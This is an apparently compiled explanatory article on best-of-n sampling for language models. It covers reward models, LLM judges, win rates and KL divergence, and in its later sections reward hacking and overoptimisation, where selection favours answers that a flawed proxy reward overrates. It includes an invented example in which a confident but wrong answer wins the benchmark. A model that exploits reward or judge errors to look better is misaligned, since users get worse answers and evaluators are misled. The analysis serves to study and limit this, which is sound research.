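# Best-of-n sampling judged on hard-prompt benchmarks: selection, scoring, reward hacking and overfitting

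## The parts of a best-of-n evaluation

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The system draws n answers to one prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms for best-of-n sampling, while Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a training method that also fine-tunes the model on the selected answers.

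To compare such a system with others, researchers often run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced one such benchmark, Arena-Hard, made up of difficult prompts from real user conversations. Its second version has 500 hard prompts, on subjects including software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Another language model judges the answers. A higher score may mean that the answers are better, that the selection has exploited mistakes in the scoring, or that someone has tuned the system to the benchmark.

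### The policy and its samples

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A model viewed this way is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The base policy is the model that generates the candidate answers. The best-of-n policy draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It is also a policy because it makes some answers likelier than others, even though the base model's parameters are unchanged.

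Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens and a high temperature spreads it out. At temperature zero, the model always outputs the most likely next token, so repeated draws give the same answer, barring numerical noise, and there is nothing to select from.

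Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common temperatures for drawing candidates. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, reports a best temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 for drawing between 10 and 100 answers from a model already trained on human feedback. The right temperature therefore depends on the model, and a best-of-n result reported without it leaves part of the base policy unspecified.

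### Preference data and the reward model

A reward model produces the scores used to select an answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that maps a prompt and an answer to a real number, such that answers with higher numbers are preferable for a given prompt. How well a particular reward model meets this definition has to be tested.

Developers usually train reward models on preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is, so converting comparisons into scores requires an assumption.

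The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%.

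To train the reward model, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the formula gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. For each pair they minimise the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the half-trained model scores the preferred answer one point below the rejected one, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training then raises the preferred answer to one point above the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.31. After training on thousands of pairs, the model ranks answers roughly as the labellers did.

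The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer for a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing scores across prompts is unreliable. The formula also assumes that all labellers choose by the same hidden scores. Liu and colleagues stress that real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and a single number per answer cannot represent their disagreements.

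### The judge, the baseline model and the win rate

In mathematics, an evaluation can check the selected answer against an answer key. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) sampled up to 128 solutions to each problem, selected one by score, and counted it as correct if its final answer matched the reference. Many requests that people bring to a chatbot have no reference answer, so Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the answers and an instruction to compare or grade them. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, models of the GPT-5 family read two answers and return 0 or 1 to indicate the winner.

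"Reward model" and "judge" describe roles more than kinds of model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used one reward model to choose among eight answers and two other reward models to judge the choice. Lambert, conversely, lists LLM judges as a type of reward model. On a hard-prompt benchmark, the reward model selects an answer before it is submitted to the benchmark, and the LLM judge then scores it.

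The judge compares each system's answer with one from a baseline model, which is the same for every system under test. The baseline model is easy to confuse with the base policy, which generates the candidates, but the two may be unrelated.

The win rate is the share of these comparisons that a system wins, with ties counted by a stated rule. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, counted a tie as half a win. With 240 wins, 60 ties and 200 losses on 500 prompts, that rule gives a win rate of 54%, while counting ties as losses would give 48%. *Random Is Hard to Beat* does not allow ties in its verdicts.

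### One prompt through the whole chain

In an invented example, a user pastes in a twenty-line Python function that merges overlapping room bookings. It mostly works, but sometimes a long booking comes out too short. She asks what is wrong and wants the smallest possible fix, because other code depends on the function. The bug occurs when a short booking lies inside a long one, because the function overwrites the long booking's end time with the short one's. A booking from 9 to 17 that contains another from 10 to 11 comes out as 9 to 11. Keeping the later of the two end times fixes this with a one-line change.

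The base policy writes four answers. The table gives each answer's reward score, the rank the judge would give it among the four, and the rank the user would give it after trying it.

| Answer | Content | Reward score | Judge's rank | User's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct one-line change with a sentence of explanation | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A rewritten function with headings and comments; the bug is gone, but the output has a new format that breaks the user's other code | 1.9 | 1 | 3 |
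| C | A long, confident account that blames unsorted input, with a full listing that adds a sort; the bug remains | 2.3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | A correct diagnosis in words, without code | 0.2 | 4 | 2 |

The best-of-4 policy returns C. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores imply that a labeller would prefer C to A about 77% of the time, which might be right for labellers who read code without running it. The judge then compares C with the baseline model's answer, which only advises the user to add print statements and look for the error herself. The judge picks C, so the benchmark records a win even though C doesn't fix the user's bug.

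If the reward model had scored A highest, the benchmark would have recorded the same win, and the user would have had her fix. If the baseline model had been stronger and had found the faulty line, C would have lost. The recorded result depends on the reward model, the judge and the baseline model, and it reflects the user's interest only to the extent that the scores and verdicts do.

Liu and colleagues write u for the true but unobserved utility of an answer and r̂ for the learned score. They argue that the error to worry about is the one at the answer the optimisation selects. A reward model can be accurate on average over the pairs in its preference data and still be badly wrong about C, the answer the user gets.

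The case is contrived so that each standard ranks a different answer first, but milder disagreement is common. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how often pairs of evaluators agreed on which of two summaries was better, where guessing would give 50%. On summaries from one of their smaller models, two labellers agreed 69% of the time, and a labeller agreed with the larger of two reward models 71% of the time. Matching a labeller about as well as another labeller did is a good result, but that reward model still disagreed with the labeller on roughly three pairs in ten. The two reward models, trained on the same comparisons, agreed with each other more often (79%) than either did with the labellers.

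Some of the disagreement was also systematic. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, whereas human evaluators chose it about 76% of the time. Averaging over a few hundred prompts tends to cancel out random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias towards longer summaries.

### From human judges to model judges

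Best-of-n took its present form at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Stiennon and colleagues were training models to summarise Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to raise the reward score. As a simple alternative, they drew several summaries at temperature 0.7 from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones, and kept the summary with the highest reward score. They drew between 8 and 512 summaries when feeding the output back into their preference data, and up to 2,048 in a separate study of how heavy selection affects quality. Labellers compared the results with the original posters' own summaries.

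Nakano and colleagues then made best-of-n the centre of their system. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it to select among 4, 16 or 64 answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 that they had tuned with human evaluations. Labellers preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the same model's answers without selection 68% of the time. When the same starting model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, its answers were preferred to the starting model's 58% of the time. The best-of-64 system also won 56% of comparisons against answers by people who had used the same browser, and 69% against the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Its three win rates differ because the opponents differ, and the Reddit comparison also used new labellers with much shorter instructions. Only the 68% isolates the effect of selection, since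 both sides of that comparison come from the same base policy.

In both projects, people gave the main verdicts. A labeller's verdict is an imperfect measure of the user's interest, and Nakano and colleagues found that their labellers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. But the only learned model between the candidate answers and a human reader was the one that selected among them. Human evaluation was already costly enough that, for their experiments on model size and number of samples, Nakano and colleagues replaced the labellers with a second reward model, trained on separate data, after checking that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n answers.

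Hard-prompt benchmarks use an LLM judge instead of human labellers to produce the reported result. A best-of-n policy's score on such a benchmark is the rate at which the judge prefers the answers that another model scored highest. The question is when a higher rate shows that the answers are better for the person who asked.

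## How best-of-n sampling selects an answer

The selection rule is short. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and for a given prompt and a chosen n it runs as follows:

1. Draw n answers from the base policy, each independently of the others.
2. Run the reward model on each answer to get n scores.
3. Find the highest score.
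4. Return the answer that has it, and discard the rest.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves the same answer on top. Stiennon and colleagues count this among the method's advantages. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score doesn't affect the choice either, because all n candidates answer the same prompt. If two different answers tie for the top score, the system needs another rule, such as taking the earlier one.

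### The distribution that selection produces

The best-of-n policy gives every possible answer a probability, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose that no two different answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base policy scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The system returns y when the best draw scores exactly as high as y, so

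$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

In one example, a prompt has three possible answers. The base policy gives the lowest-scoring answer 30% of the time, the middle one 60% and the highest-scoring one 10%. With n = 4, best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the lowest-scoring one with probability 0.3⁴, or under 1%. With n = 16, it returns the highest-scoring answer 81% of the time.

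The formula implies that selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. An answer that the base policy gives once in a million draws stays rare under best-of-16, however highly the reward model scores it.

### Beating a fresh draw

Suppose the selected answer is compared with one more answer drawn from the base policy, and the one with the higher reward model score wins. The original n answers and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. Without ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new answer wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and the selected answer with probability n/(n + 1). For n = 16, the selected answer's probability is 16/17, or 94.1%.

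Ties lower the win rate below n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues prove is an upper bound when a tie counts as half a win. In the example with three answers, best-of-4 wins about 72% of the time instead of 80%, because the fresh draw often matches the selected answer.

The 94.1% figure isn't evidence that a reward model works, because the argument requires only n + 1 interchangeable draws and a scorer that ranks them, whether or not the ranking reflects quality. A reward model that assigned random scores would give the same figure, and so would one that preferred answers with more commas, provided that it broke ties at random.

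Nakano and colleagues' best-of-64 system should beat an unselected answer up to 98.5% of the time when judged by the reward model's score, but labellers preferred its answers only 68% of the time. Labellers saw an improvement because the reward model partly agrees with them.

### How far selection moves the policy

Researchers describe the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base policy. An answer's log ratio is the natural logarithm of its probability under the best-of-n policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average log ratio over answers that the best-of-n policy returns. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure the amount of optimisation and gives a simple case. If a system keeps drawing answers until one falls in an accepted set, the divergence is the negative logarithm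 of the probability that a single draw falls in that set. Accepting only the better half of answers therefore gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. According to OpenAI, best-of-16 moves the policy about as far as keeping only the top 16% of answers.

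The derivation replaces each answer with its rank u, the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest rank among n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u under the same density is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote in 2020, and other researchers treated it as exact. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, a 2023 paper on learning from written comments, used it to calculate a value of 3.17 nats for a best-of-64 system. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is in general only an upper bound. The derivation treats rank as continuous, but a model's answers are separate texts, and a common answer occupies a range of ranks. The formula counts movement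 within that range as a change in the policy, even though the text is the same.

The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. Suppose the base policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward model scores 1 higher. With a large n, the system almost always returns 1. This at most doubles that answer's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

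The bound is looser when answers repeat more often. If no answer has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The gap becomes large when n times the probability of the top-scoring answer is well above 1, because the system has then usually found that answer already and further draws change little. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the bound was loose at around n = 20 for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models. Long answers to hard prompts rarely repeat word for word, so the bound should be close to exact on most of them. Where it is not exact, it overstates how far the best-of-n policy has moved.

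### Diminishing returns

Calculating how many points the reward score gains requires the distribution of the scores; the rank and the KL divergence are not enough. A common simplification is to assume that the base policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores. The expected gain over the average answer, in standard deviations, is then the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.54 for n = 10. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for calculating the gain for larger n.

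| n | Win rate against a fresh draw, by reward score | KL formula (nats) | Expected highest score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

If reward scores are normally distributed, the first three extra draws raise the expected maximum by about one standard deviation, the next twelve add 0.74, and the 48 after that add less than 0.6. For very large n, the expected maximum approaches √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this rate. Real scores need not be normal, and if they have a ceiling, the returns diminish faster. These gains are in the reward score, and the gold reward can fall while that score rises.

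### Every smaller n from one pool

To see how selection affects quality, a researcher needs the average quality of the selected answer at many values of n. Nakano and colleagues estimate these averages from a single pool of N answers. For each n up to N, they average the quality of the selected answer over every possible subset of n answers from the pool. This needs fewer answers than running best-of-n repeatedly for each value of n, which uses n answers per measurement.

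There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the pool by reward score from lowest to highest. The answer at position i is the best in a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight is therefore

$$w_i = \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

and the estimate is the weighted average of whatever measure of quality the researcher has chosen. With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. The lowest-scoring answer is never the better of a pair, the next wins one pair, the third wins two and the highest wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

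Applied to the four answers to the room-booking question, the method gives these weights:

| Answer (reward score) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (0.2) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (1.1) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| B (1.9) | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C (2.3) | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Average reward score | 1.38 | 1.97 | 2.20 | 2.30 |

As n grows, the average reward score rises, but the chance of returning A, the one-line fix the user wanted, drops from 25% to 17% and then to zero.

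The estimator is unbiased because any n answers from the pool are n independent draws from the base policy. It is still noisy when n is close to N. At n = N there is only one subset, so the estimate uses a single selected answer per prompt. The estimator also requires a quality measurement for nearly every answer in the pool. These measurements cost little with a second reward model, which Nakano and colleagues used, but a lot with an LLM judge or human labellers.

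### What selection costs

A best-of-n system generates n candidates and scores each one with the reward model to produce the single answer the user sees. At n = 16 and 500 tokens per candidate, the system generates 8,000 tokens and discards 7,500. Scoring is usually faster than generation if the two models are similar in size, because the reward model processes a finished answer in one pass while the base policy generates it token by token. The candidates are independent, so the system can generate and score them in parallel with enough hardware. The user then waits for the slowest candidate and its score, but the total computation still grows in proportion to n.

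Studying best-of-n at large n requires generating many answers. Aouad and colleagues tested sizes up to 8,192 by drawing that many answers to each of 128 test prompts, just over a million in all. The subset estimator let them reuse the same answers for every smaller n.

Beirami and colleagues discuss two variants of best-of-n. "Rewind-and-repeat" draws one answer at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. This takes ten draws on average if one answer in ten qualifies, but an easy prompt may take only one. They found that it raised reward more than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, though best-of-n reached a given win rate with less KL divergence. Blockwise best-of-n selects after every block of tokens rather than after the whole answer. It can reach a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller, but it needs a reward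 model that can score unfinished answers.

### Temperature and diversity

*CarBoN* (2025) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. At very low temperatures, extra candidates helped little because they were too similar. At 1.6, the model struggled to solve the problems at all. The researchers chose 0.8.

The best temperature also depends on the mix of prompts. Pass@n, the probability that at least one of n answers is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each draw is correct with probability p. Suppose that a higher temperature lowers p from 90% to 70% on an easy problem and raises it from 1% to 3% on a hard one. With a single draw, the loss on the easy problem outweighs the gain on the hard one. With 64 draws, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, while the chance of solving the hard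 one rises from 47% to 86%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives this explanation for why high temperatures help at large n, though for any one problem the best temperature is the same at every n.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) adds that the sampling strategy matters most for questions that the model gets right about once in n draws. Much easier or much harder questions hardly affect the choice of strategy, so one well-tuned temperature is often enough.

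Raising the sampling temperature can't always restore diversity that training has removed. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) counted candidates with different scores on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. A pool held 4.04 such candidates on average when it came from the base model, and 1.33 after training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. A model trained for diversity did worse than the GRPO model on single answers (0.66 against 0.735), but its best answer out of 30 scored about 0.08 higher. Raising the temperature barely changed the best-of-30 gap. The base model had the most varied pool but the lowest best-of-30 score, because many of its candidates scored zero.

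Some systems sample the candidates in one pool at different temperatures, as *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) does in a small illustration. The candidates then come from different distributions, so the n/(n + 1) result and the KL formula don't apply without modification.

### Methods that resemble best-of-n

Pass@n involves no selection. It counts a problem as solved if any of the n candidates matches the answer key, even if the user might never see that candidate. Best-of-n accuracy on the same candidates therefore cannot exceed pass@n. *Diverse Preference Learning* appears to use "best-of-N success" for what others call pass@n.

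Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model. Suppose five solutions to a problem end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 18, with reward scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Majority voting returns 12 and best-of-5 returns 15. If the correct answer is 18, both are wrong, but pass@5 counts the problem as solved. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each final answer and returns the one with the highest total, which here is 12, with 1.0 against 0.9 for 15. Both kinds of voting need answers that can match exactly, so they are of little use for an essay or an open request for advice.

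Soft best-of-n draws the same candidates but selects one at random, giving each a probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is its reward score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, selection approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 1, the room-booking system would return C 48% of the time and A 14%. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the soft version depends on the size of the score differences. Researchers use it to limit reward hacking. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar rule with a "temperature" that controls how sharply selection favours high scores. This setting is separate from the temperature used to generate the candidates.

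Developers can also fine-tune a model on the selected answers, as Meta did with Llama 2. The resulting model needs only one draw per prompt, and it can serve as the base policy for another round of best-of-n.

Reinforcement learning trains the model directly on the reward score. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues describe, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. Each update builds on the last, so training can turn an answer that the starting model almost never gave into a common one, which best-of-n with a modest n cannot do.

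Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning also increase KL divergence at very different rates. Stiennon and colleagues found that at the same average reward, people judged the two methods' outputs about equally good, but the reinforcement learning model had moved farther from the starting model. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Part of the reason is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. If training made a model open every answer with the same greeting, the divergence would rise even if the reward model ignored greetings.

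### Near-identical candidates and prompts with no right answer

Best-of-n sampling can change the distribution over exact texts while hardly changing the distribution over meanings. This happens when all sixteen candidates give the same explanation in slightly different words. If their scores differ even in the third decimal place, there are no ties, and the selected answer beats a fresh draw 94.1% of the time by reward score. The KL formula gives 1.84 nats, which is close to the true value if no wording is common. Yet any of the sixteen would have served the user equally well. If the candidates are identical, as they nearly are when the prompt asks for the capital of France, the true divergence is close to zero and the win rate is close to 50%.

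On a hard prompt, every candidate may be wrong. If the base policy is right once in a hundred draws, sixteen candidates are all wrong 85% of the time, and sixty-four are all wrong 53% of the time. Best-of-n always returns a candidate, so in these cases it returns the wrong answer that the reward model scores highest. Even a perfect reward model could only choose the least harmful mistake. A low top score isn't a dependable warning, since scores aren't comparable across prompts.

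## Why a higher reward score can mean a worse answer

Adding a candidate to the pool can never lower the pool's highest reward score, so the proxy reward of the selected answers rises with n, whatever happens to their quality. Often quality rises too, though by less than the reward model predicts, and the user is still better off than with fewer candidates. In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising past some value of n while the gold reward falls, so a smaller n would have served the user better. Khalaf and colleagues call the value of n at which this decline begins the hacking threshold.

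Best-of-n sampling is like an auction. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it, which economists call the winner's curse. Likewise, the answer with the highest score tends to be one the reward model has overrated. But an overrated answer can still be better than the ones it beat, so the winner's curse alone doesn't explain why quality would fall.

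### Why random error only disappoints

Suppose that the reward score of an answer is its quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the top score, or 1.25. The quality of the selected answer therefore averages 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the scores had no error.

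Gao and colleagues prove the general rule. If V is the quality, X the error and s the observed score, all measured from their averages, then

$$E[V \mid V + X = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

When the error variance is nine times the quality variance, one tenth of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Best-of-16 then raises the score by 5.58 and quality by 0.56, which is a small improvement for sixteen answers. Because the fraction is positive and the same at every score, a higher top score always means higher expected quality.

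The same reasoning applies to any reward model for which average answer quality rises with the score across the whole range of scores. Increasing n raises the top score, so the selected answer gets better on average. Its average quality can fall only if answers get worse on average as the score rises somewhere in the range of high scores.

### What can make quality fall

Gao and colleagues discuss the possible causes using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the types of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The random error described above is the type called regressional Goodhart.

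Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length and then overrate answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Causal Goodhart occurs when selection favours a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length can give a longer answer with no more information. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the reward model, and Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives two prevailing explanations of overoptimisation, unfamiliar answers and spurious correlations, which roughly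 match the extremal and causal types.

Errors confined to the highest proxy scores are enough to make the true reward of the selected answer fall. Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 answers to one prompt and constructed a proxy reward that equals the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score means a lower true one. If the top 5% of answers are misscored, the proxy is still exactly right for the other 95%. But best-of-16 returns a misscored answer 56% of the time, and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time.

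Errors unrelated to quality can also cancel the benefit of selection if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In an invented example, a reward model scores every answer perfectly, except that it adds a bonus to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. The bonuses vary widely and are much larger than any difference in quality. Selection picks the best answer from a pool with no bonuses. In any other pool, it picks the answer with the largest bonus, which is on average no better than a single draw. In a variant of the example, the answers that get bonuses are on average one standard deviation worse than the rest.

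| n | Quality gain with normal error of equal variance | Quality gain with rare bonuses on random answers | Quality gain with rare bonuses on poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 | −0.97 |

When the reward model's error is normally distributed, answer quality keeps rising as the number of candidates, n, grows. When the model adds bonuses at random, quality peaks between n = 100 and n = 200, then falls back to that of an unselected answer. Quality drops below that level only when the bonuses go to poor answers. At n = 16, however, both reward models with bonuses pick better answers than the one with normal error, so a test at small n would favour a reward model that fails at large n.

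*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of this contrast. It considers a system that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. Both results assume that the error is independent of quality. If the error has much heavier tails than quality, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tails are light enough, their average quality grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

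Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. If the errors are also light-tailed, the gold reward can fall only if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. The features that earn an undeserved score may be ones that people dislike. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the tails of the scores rather than the errors, and 16,000 samples are too few to show much about one-in-a-million answers.

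Even when a reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality, they can still lead best-of-n to pick worse answers if their spread depends on quality. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but mediocre ones erratically. As n grows, the highest scores eventually go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, however many excellent answers the pool contains.

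### The founding experiment

Like Nakano and colleagues, Gao and colleagues replaced costly human labellers with a reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project on training models to follow instructions. They used it to score pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. Each proxy selected answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and the gold model scored those answers.

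Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward first rose with n and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base policy, the curve fits

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where R is the gain in gold reward, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

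The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 147 by the standard KL formula. The gain is 0.90 at n = 16, 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 at n = 1,000, and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Stopping well before the peak loses little of the gain, and the decline after it is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

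The location of the peak is much more sensitive. Doubling β to 0.5 halves the best d to 1, which lowers the best n from 147 to about 6. Anyone setting n from such a curve therefore needs good estimates of both coefficients for their own reward model.

In the experiment, β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger reward models allowed more selection before the gold reward fell. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of selection but barely changed the divergence at which the gold reward peaked. Gao and colleagues interpret β as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart, but their experiment didn't separate the causes, and the dependent errors that Kwa and colleagues propose would also fit the curve.

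For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted best, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it also reached a larger divergence before the gold reward fell. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

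Later experiments found similar curves in other setups. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a different gold reward model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern without a separate reward model. They studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a policy on preference pairs. As the policy moved farther from its starting point, its win rate on summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell.

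### How much selection the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, starting from an idealised model. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock relevant. A developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and may move the policy by at most K nats from the base policy. No method of using the comparisons can then gain more than

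$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

A policy that stays within K nats of the base policy can't make very rare answers common, and with normally distributed rewards, very good answers are very rare. Together, these two limits cap the gain at σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons limits how much selection can improve an answer. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. Even perfect use of the data could do no better than pick the best of the 2pM known answers, and the highest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

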